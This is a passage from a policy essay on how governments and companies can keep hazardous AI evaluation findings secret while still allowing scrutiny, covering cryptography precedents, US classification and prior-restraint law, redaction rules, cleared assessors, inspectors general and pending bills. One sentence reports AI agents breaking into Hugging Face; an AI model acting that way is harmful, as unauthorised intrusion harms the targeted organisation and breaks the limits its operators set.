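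It is harder for a panel to judge how dangerous the weaknesses are, because that depends on how thousands of organisations use the affected algorithms. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, Schneier (2026) distinguished between a result that is a bombshell for cryptographers and one that lets somebody read real traffic. The people who run the systems can often tell which kind of result they are facing, but a panel can't consult them if it isn't allowed to tell them what it has found.

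The flaw Blaze found suggests that a panel must also be free to examine the whole system. If officials ask five experts only about the cipher, they can truthfully announce that the experts found nothing wrong, even if there is a flaw elsewhere in the system. For the same reason, a panel needs to publish what it was asked, what it left out, how long it had and who its members were. The Clipper panel did most of this. Anthropic and OpenAI have named no outside reviewers of the December weaknesses.

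Panels are also a better substitute for public review when the work will eventually become public, because their members know that others will check their judgment. The Clipper panel's reputation depended in part on what academics found in 1998.

### How far AI evaluation resembles cryptography

Mistakes are harder to catch in AI evaluations than in cryptography. When a cryptographer claims a complete break of a cipher, others can check that the attack recovers the key. A model's score on a hacking test depends heavily on how the testers ran the test, and no proof can show that the model could not have scored higher. To check the score, reviewers would have to rerun the test or at least read the logs closely.

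Mistakes in the questions are common as well. In 2024 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues rechecked MMLU, a widely used public test of general knowledge, and estimated that 6.5 percent of its questions contained errors. They found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they examined. They could check because the questions were public, and by then developers had been quoting MMLU scores for years. Suppose a classified test has 100 questions, ten of them with wrong answers in the key, and a threshold of 60 correct answers. A model that answers 65 percent of the questions correctly would score about 58 or 59, and officials could conclude that it was below the threshold. Hacking tests avoid some of these errors, since a program can check whether the model got in, but testers can still accidentally set an impossible task.

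Cleared reviewers could catch such errors if they include people who build AI tests as well as experts in weapons or hacking, but many test builders can't get clearances. This makes the case for open review stronger in AI than in cryptography, where the NSA had much of the world's expertise.

Outsiders can sometimes test a product without seeing the secret information, as Blaze did. Once a model is on sale, anyone can try to make it do something that officials concluded it couldn't do, and a single success refutes them. It is much harder to show that officials were wrong to call a model dangerous. If an academic can't reproduce the danger, the model may be harmless, but its safeguards may have stopped her, or she may have used worse tools than the government did.

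Officials decide whether to hold back a model before its release, when outsiders can't test it unless the developer gives them access. Corrections also have to come faster than they did in cryptography, because most frontier models are out of date within a year or two. Blaze's correction took ten months, and the public waited about 15 years to learn why IBM's tables looked the way they did. An error in a classified evaluation could easily go uncorrected until the model is obsolete.

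## Whether a government can classify private AI research

Under Executive Order 13526, American officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They might also want to keep AI research secret when it comes from private researchers, many of whom have never held a clearance or signed a nondisclosure agreement. Suppose a doctoral student finds a way to train a capable model with a tenth of the usual computing power and plans to post her paper online. Officials can't classify the paper unless she did the work for the government. To keep it secret against her will, they would need a law that covers private work. Two American statutes do that, one for nuclear weapons and one for patents.

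### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of "special nuclear material" such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Information that fits the definition is secret from the moment someone creates it, without anyone having to stamp a document, even if its creator is a private citizen working only from public sources. This is why people call it "born secret". An author breaks the law by disclosing it with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The government can also ask a court to block the disclosure beforehand.

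The Atomic Energy Act may already cover some of what AI models write. If a chatbot worked out an accurate nuclear bomb design, the text would presumably be Restricted Data, because the definition depends on the subject, not the author. No court seems to have considered this.

A paper on training AI models more cheaply is not Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, however dangerous the resulting models might be. But *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI, treats the act as a ready template for a law that would classify AI research.

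### Secrecy orders on patent applications

An inventor who wants a patent has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep that description secret. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor 2026) explains that the patent office screens applications against a list of sensitive technologies and sends possible matches to the relevant agency. If the agency finds that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the inventor receives a secrecy order. The order holds up the patent and forbids her and anyone else who knows of the invention to reveal it. In peacetime officials must renew the order every year, but can do so indefinitely. An inventor who violates the order can lose her patent and be imprisoned for up to two years.

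She can appeal within the government and ask for compensation, though a House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real". She also can't easily tell in advance whether her work is at risk. The last readable version of the American list, which includes inflatable boats, dates from 1971, and officials blacked out almost all of the 2009 version. Britain has a similar power over patents, but released its 2008 list with few redactions.

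The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the patent office's figures up to fiscal 2024. The 2025 figures come from two less authoritative sources, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* and, for private inventors, a talk titled *Your patent sucks*. The 2025 total is at least consistent with the 2024 total, since 6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543.

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year end | New orders | Orders rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
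|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

Most secrecy orders go to government employees and contractors, who expect them. The closest precedent for an AI researcher is probably the case of George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, who received an order in 1978 for an encryption device. The government withdrew the order within about two months, after he and his university protested.

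The act would do little to stop the doctoral student, because it applies only to people who seek a patent. Even if she wanted one, American law would give her a year to file after publishing her work, and by the time she filed there would be nothing left to keep secret. Nestor argues that Congress weakened secrecy orders when it widened these exceptions in a reform that took effect in 2013.

Courts have not decided whether secrecy orders on private inventors violate the right to free speech. In the main case, the inventors of a defence against heat-seeking missiles sued the Air Force. In 2015 a federal judge refused to hear their free speech claim because the government had already lifted the order. An inventor who obeys an order until it ends may therefore be too late to challenge it.

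### Bans before publication

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication rather than a punishment afterwards. A successful ban prevents the public from reading the work and judging whether the government overreacted, as it could if the punishment came after publication.

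In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said that a government could still block publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by one other justice, wrote that a court could stop publication only if the disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Lower courts have since treated his wording as the test for publication bans on national security grounds.

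Agreements with the government make a large difference. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, lost his earnings from a book because he had promised to submit it for review and did not. The student has made no such promise, so the government would have to meet the full test.

Britain has no equally strong rule. In the 1980s its courts kept newspapers from reporting much of *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoir, for more than two years, even after the book went on sale in the United States.

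### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Energy Department to check the accuracy of an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, a freelancer named Howard Morland, had no clearance and said his information was already public. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

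Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, first proposed mediation by two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer. When the parties did not agree to it, he banned publication of the disputed technical passages in an article about the hydrogen bomb. The article contained ideas he couldn't find in public sources, and he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. He also saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

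Warren decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly banning the article would damage press freedom, which a later court could repair, while wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. People who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone can make the same argument for suppressing AI research. But this argument can justify almost any ban if the imagined disaster is bad enough, so a court also has to ask how likely the disaster is. Warren found that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage" by helping other countries build the bomb sooner, but he also made the much weaker claim that the article "could possibly" let a medium-sized country move faster.

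The information became public despite the ban. In May a researcher working for the magazine's side found government reports with similar information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, where officials had released them by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then abandoned the case, and the appeals court dismissed it on 1 October without ruling on the ban (Seventh Circuit, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The Progressive ran the article in its November issue.

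The case therefore remains one trial judge's decision, which other courts need not follow. Both sides in the AI debate can still cite it. Warren relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act, and Congress has passed no such act for AI. But he also wrote that the danger would have justified a ban without any statute.

### Bernstein's encryption program

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. The State Department told him that Snuffle counted as a munition and that he needed an export licence. Putting the code online would count as an export because foreigners could read it.

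Bernstein sued in February 1995. A trial judge ruled that source code was speech and struck down the licensing rules. Bill Clinton then moved most encryption licensing to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the judge struck down the new rules as well.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of three appeal judges, Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, upheld that decision by two to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, much as economists use graphs. The rules let officials refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which hardly limited them. Officials had 90 days to decide, but the deadline no longer applied if they referred an application to the president. Applicants couldn't appeal to a court. Nelson, dissenting, thought encryption code was mainly a tool, so exporting it was more like conduct than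 speech.

The majority called its ruling narrow and did not say that all software is speech. The government never argued that publishing Snuffle would cause immediate danger. The judges objected mainly to how officials made decisions, so a scheme with clear criteria, firm deadlines and court review might have survived.

That September the appeals court withdrew the opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case, as Hug (1999) ordered in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*. The government changed its encryption rules in January 2000, and Bernstein asked to return the case to the trial court. The rehearing never took place, according to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003). A government lawyer later told the trial court that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules, and the case ended in 2003, as Bernstein (2003) announced in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*.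 Bernstein had won four rulings and could publish, but the case left no binding precedent. A different appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but told judges to consider what the code does as well as what it expresses.

### What a law to classify AI research would face

Mark and Scher's argument about classifying AI research runs roughly as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects academic AI research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly.
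2. If officials classify a private author's research and enforce the classification by stopping her from publishing, they impose a prior restraint.
3. They must therefore show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.
4. No existing law gives an agency the power to classify private AI research, so Congress would have to pass one.

Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Both authors call research classification a sound policy. They have little reason to exaggerate the obstacles, so their doubts deserve some weight.

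The fourth step rests on recent Supreme Court decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. The obvious substitute, the Defense Production Act, exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence, and its power to obtain chips does not extend to suppressing papers. Export controls give officials more room to act, as Anthropic learned in June 2026. They work better against a company's models and unpublished technology than against the student's paper, because they generally exempt published work and fundamental research.

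The third step is the hardest for the government. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI's destructive power had not yet been demonstrated, unlike the bomb's. The evidence of danger is stronger now, because in the past year AI agents have broken into Hugging Face and AI models have found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. But the test concerns what a particular publication would do. A working attack on encryption that banks can't quickly replace might well meet it, since a thief could use the attack the same day. A cheaper training method does harm only if someone obtains the chips, trains a dangerous model and misuses it, and a judge would struggle to call that harm direct or immediate.

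The government could probably restrict the release of a model more easily than the publication of a paper. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment does not protect a model's weights, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an idea. That is plausible, but one of their arguments is weak. They say the *Bernstein* judges denied that object code, the machine-readable form of a program, is speech, but Judge Fletcher and her colleagues wrote in a footnote that they expressed no opinion on the question.

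### What enforcement would demand

Even if a law survived in court, the government would still have to enforce it. Scher (2026) asked in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* how governments could check compliance with an international ban on certain AI research. A ban goes further than classification, which would let authorised people continue the work in secret. But inspectors face a similar problem under either system, because they have to find out what researchers are doing on their own computers.

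AI research experiments can be small. Scher cites an analysis of the technical advances used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of those advances with fewer than eight high-end AI chips, or roughly 10²¹ operations. Eight H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed would perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing an idea at full scale takes far more chips, which makes the work easier to detect.

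Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, which is a more manageable number to watch. His 28 possible measures include rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, review of papers before publication, polygraphs and sting operations. He doesn't recommend all of them, and says some might prove undesirable.

Most large AI companies could probably tolerate auditors and code reviews, which resemble what banks and nuclear plants already accept. Applied to universities, the same measures would put many people under surveillance for work that is now legal. Officials would also have to define the forbidden research, which Scher leaves open. "The design of atomic weapons" is a fairly clear category, but dangerous AI research is harder to define because the same training method can improve a translation program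 or a hacking tool.

Scher guesses informally that criminal penalties would cut the effort on banned research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. AI systems could undo much of that reduction. If they made each remaining researcher ten times as productive, 10 percent of the effort would yield as much as before. Copies of an AI system are also harder to find than human researchers, though monitoring them raises fewer legal objections.

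### The case for leaving research open

American policy has long favoured openness for basic research. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, examined fears that the Soviet Union was exploiting American science. It found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of Western technology, but little of it through universities and open publication. The panel argued that the country would be safer staying ahead through research than trying to hide it. Short of classification, it would have allowed limited controls only where a technology met all of these conditions:

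- it is developing quickly, with little time between basic science and use
- it has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term
- the United States is the only source, or other countries that have it guard it equally well

Frontier AI easily meets the first condition, and some AI research meets the second and third if a present-day rival is substituted for the Soviet Union. The fourth is the main obstacle because Chinese developers publish their methods and release models that anyone can download. An American ban would therefore often suppress something that foreign researchers already know or will soon discover.

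Ronald Reagan turned much of this thinking into policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied science whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. Under the directive, such research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires controlling federally funded fundamental research, officials must classify it. Otherwise, they may restrict its publication only as statutes provide.

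No president is known to have revoked the directive, and universities still relied on it in 2025. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that it remained in force. The Pentagon told its research offices to follow it in 2010, and JASON recommended reaffirming it in 2019. Agencies have tightened their checks on the foreign ties of the scientists they fund, but this affects who does the research more than what researchers may publish.

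NSDD-189 protects AI research less than its reputation suggests. A president can replace it at any time, and it restrains officials only in how they treat government-funded research. It also excludes proprietary research, which makes up most of the leading AI companies' work. Those companies already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

### How AI knowledge differs from nuclear knowledge

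Scientists, rather than officials, began nuclear secrecy. In 1940 physicists in the United States, encouraged by Leo Szilard, started withholding papers that might help Germany build a bomb. One paper contained a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. Mark and Scher recount that German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Withholding the paper may therefore have set back the German programme.

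That secret was valuable partly because few laboratories could do the experiment. Physical obstacles have also helped nuclear secrecy ever since. A country that learns how a bomb works still needs uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are large, expensive and fairly easy to spot. When Warren ruled in 1979, by his count 26 years after the first American test, only five countries had the hydrogen bomb. It is hard to say how much of that delay was due to secrecy and how much to the cost of the plants.

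AI knowledge varies widely in how easily people can use it. Attack code and model weights are nearly ready to use, so governments have the strongest argument for keeping those secret. A method for training frontier models is closer to a bomb design, because using it at full scale takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can count chips and inspect data centres far more easily than they can stop researchers in several countries from discovering the same method.

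## Ways to protect hazardous details and keep scrutiny

Officials and companies can usually publish part of a test report, publish it later, or show it to an outsider they trust, rather than publish it all at once or hide it. Each option lets somebody scrutinize the people who wrote the report, though often not the public.

Three hypothetical findings help to compare the options. The first is a working exploit, a program that breaks into hospital databases through an unpatched flaw. A criminal could use it the same day. The second is an overall score for how much a model helps a novice plan a biological weapon. A criminal could learn from it, at most, which model to try. The third is the threshold above which the government delays a model's release, a rule that can't be used as a weapon.

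### Public summaries with secret annexes

Officials can publish their conclusions and put the dangerous details in a classified annex. People who can read both, mainly the congressional intelligence committees and the agency's inspector general, can check that they match. Everyone else has to trust the public version, which can mislead them. The public Iraq white paper of 2002 left out most of the disagreement in the classified version.

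Officials can largely prevent this by recording every dissent in both versions. The intelligence agencies nearly did so in their August 2021 public summary on the origins of Covid-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure with low confidence, one agency favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and three couldn't decide. But the summary didn't name the agencies, so readers couldn't tell whether the dissenter had relevant expertise. The FBI's director confirmed in 2023 that the dissenter was the FBI.

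### Public criteria and secret questions

AI testers can keep their questions secret but publish what a test measures, how they score it and what follows from a given score, much as examination boards publish the syllabus but not the questions. Outsiders can then object that the test leaves something out, but they can't check whether the answer key is right.

Publishing old test questions would help outsiders check the answer key. If a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on ten, a random 20 will include at least one of the bad ones about 90 percent of the time. Testers who replaced 20 questions a year and published the old ones could therefore give outsiders a good chance of spotting a carelessly written key. The choice has to be random, since officials who pick the questions can hold back the embarrassing ones. The method suits hacking tests built on old software flaws, but not questions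 about nuclear weapons, which stay dangerous after testers retire them.

### Release on a fixed date

Security researchers who find a software flaw often give the company a deadline to fix it before they publish the details. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes 45 days after reporting the flaw, whether or not it has been patched, and Google's Project Zero normally waits 90 days. Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, while withholding the technical details. Anyone can then check whether Google keeps to its date.

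Governments are worse at releasing secrets on schedule. A 1992 law set October 2017 as the date for releasing the last records on John F. Kennedy's assassination, unless the president certified that disclosure would do identifiable harm. Trump and then Biden postponed the release of thousands of records, and most of the remainder came out only in March 2025. Officials have to renew patent secrecy orders every year, but they seldom let one lapse. A release date achieves little if officials can easily postpone it. They would probably do so less often if a named person had to publish a reason for each extension.

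Cryptographic hashes could make a delayed release easier to trust. Officials could publish the hash of a secret threshold today and the threshold itself in a year, and anyone could confirm that they hadn't changed it to suit a particular company. They would have to add a long random string to the threshold before hashing it. Otherwise, if the threshold were a whole number between 0 and 100, an outsider could find it by hashing all 101 possibilities.

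### Redaction rules in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under the act, large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must report on each new frontier model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the removed text for five years.

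Under California's SB 53, a reader might learn that a company removed four paragraphs of laboratory instructions for public safety, which is much better than not knowing that anything was removed. But the company judges its own redactions, and the law doesn't require it to routinely send the full text to the state. A company could hide an embarrassing test result for years by calling it a trade secret. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state, so it matters how strictly officials judge whether a redaction is "necessary".

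The July version of a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would close part of this gap. It would require a developer that redacted a publication to send an unredacted copy to the under secretary for AI security, a new official in the Commerce Department. The under secretary could also set standards for the justifications.

The federal clause is otherwise looser than California's. It omits the word "necessary" and adds the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the permitted grounds for redaction. A safety report mostly describes how a company prevents risks, so a company could use that phrase to redact most of its report.

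The number of pages released is a poor measure of disclosure. Protect Democracy's FOIA request produced 132 pages in September, but they revealed the government's AI framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

All these arrangements leave outsiders dependent on whoever wrote the summary, the questions or the redactions. An alternative is to let some outsiders see everything.

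In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026), Mingyan Liu proposed this for the classified testing regime. Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 has the director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the access and the expertise to catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess who deserves to be one.

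The proposal would leave the order's goals alone and change two things. The Defense Department would designate some federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are research institutions that depend on federal money but that contractors run, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). Liu names four candidates, which have already worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies involved:

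- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

The centres would sit between the developers and the agencies, and cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud computing services. Under FedRAMP, an accredited outside assessor tests the service and federal officials decide whether to authorise it.

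The comparison with FedRAMP makes the proposal look slightly better than it is. FedRAMP's assessors test against security controls that NIST publishes, so a company that fails can cite them to dispute the result. Under the executive order, the benchmark would stay classified. However, the research centres would not take money from AI developers, whereas cloud companies normally pay their own FedRAMP assessors.

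Liu concedes that another step would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. That is plausible, though the government has at most 30 days. If time ran short, a centre could check the benchmark thoroughly once and then re-examine only a sample of the models.

The other, simpler change is for NIST, consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A water utility, for example, could then see whether it qualified. Officials could still favour their friends among the firms that met the criteria, so they would also need to publish how many firms applied and how many they turned down.

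### Whether defence-funded centres are independent enough

The case for the centres' independence rests mainly on their separation from industry. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers' money, so they gain nothing if a model is not given the label. This gives them an advantage over most private evaluators.

But Liu's complaint was about the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, and the department sponsors all four centres. The NSA itself sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, which would therefore be checking its own sponsor. The other three answer to a different part of the department. Still, sponsors decide at least every five years whether to renew their agreements, and a centre that embarrassed a powerful agency might reasonably worry about the next review. Federal rules require the centres to act objectively and independently.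 The Congressional Research Service is more cautious, listing the capacity for independent advice among the benefits that the long relationship "is presumed to convey".

How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. A centre would have little reason to hide a broken test question or a badly configured model, and the NSA would probably be glad to hear about it. A centre seems less likely to announce that officials had set the threshold to suit one company, or had overruled its findings without a good reason. Under Liu's plan the agencies make the final decision, so a centre that disagreed would need somewhere to raise its objections.

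A few remedies would be fairly easy to adopt. A centre could send each report to the NSA and the congressional intelligence committees at the same time. It could publish a yearly count of how often officials rejected its advice. And one of the assessors could answer to a different department. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories are also federally funded centres with cleared staff, and several of them already belonged to the TRAINS taskforce. Energy Department experts were freer to disagree with the CIA about Iraq's aluminium tubes partly because the CIA didn't employ them.

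The Defense Department's centres would be clearly better than having no assessor. They would check the NSA's technique better than its judgement, and the citizenship rule would still exclude most foreign researchers.

### Inspectors general

Federal agencies have inspectors general, who investigate waste, abuse and broken rules. The president nominates and the Senate confirms the NSA's inspector general, who has staff with security clearances and reports to both Congress and the agency's director. The inspector general is probably the official best placed to find out whether the NSA held two rival companies to the same standard, because the inspector general can read the files on both.

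Such offices can report publicly on a secret programme without revealing how it works. In July 2009, five inspectors general published a short unclassified report on the surveillance programme that Senator Rockefeller had felt unable to evaluate in 2003, and put the details in a classified one. The unclassified report said that most intelligence officials had trouble naming specific successes to which the programme had directly contributed. The Justice Department's inspector general also found it "extraordinary and inappropriate" that officials had relied on a single lawyer for the first legal assessment. But the programme had begun in 2001, and Congress had to pass a law to get the review.

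Inspectors general can recommend changes but can't order them, and few employ people who could tell a good hacking test from a bad one. The defence secretary can also block some of the Pentagon inspector general's work on national security grounds, but must tell Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

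### The auditors due by 31 December

AI companies are about to hire their own outside checkers. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House and made four commitments without dates.

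*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on the dates on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

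The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. That deadline includes no clearance requirement or right to publish.

The auditors would mostly not need clearances, because officials can't normally classify a company's own tests and records. They would need clearances to read the NSA's classified findings about a model, or the threshold the model had to pass. Their contracts will determine whether they may publish what they find. A company that wanted an auditor less likely to publish than METR could presumably find one.

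Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. They asked for audits that were "both mandatory and conducted independently".

The July FRONTIER bill would set stricter terms. It would require large developers to have annual audits of whether they were following their own safety frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result. The developer could make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid notes and copies, much as in a SCIF. But it would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

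### Three bills in Congress

Three bills before Congress in early December would make outside testing compulsory. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan; a July version also had Republican backing | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy |
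| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block release |

The choice of tester also affects who can keep the results secret. Officials could classify what government evaluators find, but usually not what a private verifier finds. Access to the private verifier's findings would depend on the law and the company's confidentiality terms.

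FRONTIER's July text would let a company impose confidentiality on a verifier only if the restrictions were "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and business information. The verifier would report at least every six months and would have to describe any serious limit on what it could see. Each report would go to the regulator and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften the findings first.

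Developers would also have to publish the results of each catastrophic-risk assessment before or when they released a new model. If a release was confidential for security reasons, which would cover early access for trusted partners, the developer could wait until the model's first ordinary release to publish, provided the regulator had the report. A delay of a few weeks is sensible, but the clause has no time limit. If a model only ever went to trusted partners, the public might never see its report.

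The bill is inconsistent in at least one place. One clause gives the regulator the redacted version of the yearly audit, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything a developer redacts before publishing. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the bill would also exempt verifiers' reports from FOIA once the regulator had them. That exemption is reasonable in exchange for candour if the published summaries are good, but if they aren't, journalists would have no other way to learn the findings.

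*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes SAFE AI, whose sponsors promise mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, with civil penalties for violations. The power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately, but most of the measures would start only after 18 months. Several generations of models would have been released and replaced by then.

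People who want safer AI disagree about who should test it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that nobody yet has tests good enough to show that a model is safe, and that licensed private verifiers would develop them sooner. It adds that the best small evaluators now rely on whatever access they can negotiate, and that a legal right of access would fix this.

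Government testers aren't automatically independent either. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's testing unit to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). An evaluator who takes informal instructions from the White House may be under as much pressure as one who takes a company's money. SAFE AI's evaluators would need protection from both kinds of pressure.

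### The exploit, the score and the threshold

The arrangements suit different kinds of finding:

| Arrangement | Working exploit | Biological risk score | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary, secret annex | Good, if the summary doesn't point attackers to the flaw | Good: publish the score and hide the tasks | Good: describe the capability and hide the exact number |
| Public criteria, secret questions | Little use, since the exploit is a result and not a test | Good: biologists can dispute what the test measures | Good, if the criteria include the threshold |
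| Fixed release date | Good, if people install the patch in time | Unnecessary for the score, unsafe for laboratory details | Useful for later checks, too late for a company that is waiting |
| Redaction with reasons | Good: remove the code and say so | Risky if the company can hide a bad score | Depends on the government, which holds the number |
| Cleared outside assessor | Can confirm that it works | Can rerun the test | Can check the number and how officials apply it |
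| Inspector general | Can check that officials warned the maintainers | Can compare the public and secret versions | Can check that rivals got equal treatment |
| Auditor hired by the company | Can check how the company handled it | Can check the company's own score | Can't see a classified number without a clearance |

For the exploit, the order of disclosure matters most. The testers can tell the maintainers at once, announce the deadline, and describe the flaw after the patch has spread. They may never need to publish the attack code, because a good description is usually enough for defenders. If the flaw is in old hospital equipment that nobody can patch, disclosing it on a fixed date would eventually help attackers exploit it. Officials would do better to warn the hospitals privately and have someone outside the agency review the decision to withhold the details every few months.

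A published biological score can show how much a model helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon without revealing how to acquire one. In May 2025 Anthropic published such a score for its model Claude Opus 4, from a trial in which people drafted acquisition plans. Those with the model averaged 63 percent, and those with only the internet averaged 25 percent. A ranking of every model with its safeguards removed would be more useful to a terrorist, but he would still need to get past the safeguards and then do the laboratory work. Testers can leave the tasks and the failed steps out of the published results and let biologists with security clearances check them.

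The hacking threshold causes the most trouble because the people it affects need to know it straight away. Officials can tell a company in confidence why they are holding its model, but that doesn't help a smaller rival deciding whether to build a similar one, or a hospital waiting to use it. FRONTIER's July text is more open about its own thresholds. The bill itself states the amounts of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law. The under secretary would have to review them every two years and publish the conclusion with its reasons. The NSA could also publish its reasons whenever it moved the hacking threshold, even if it kept the number secret.
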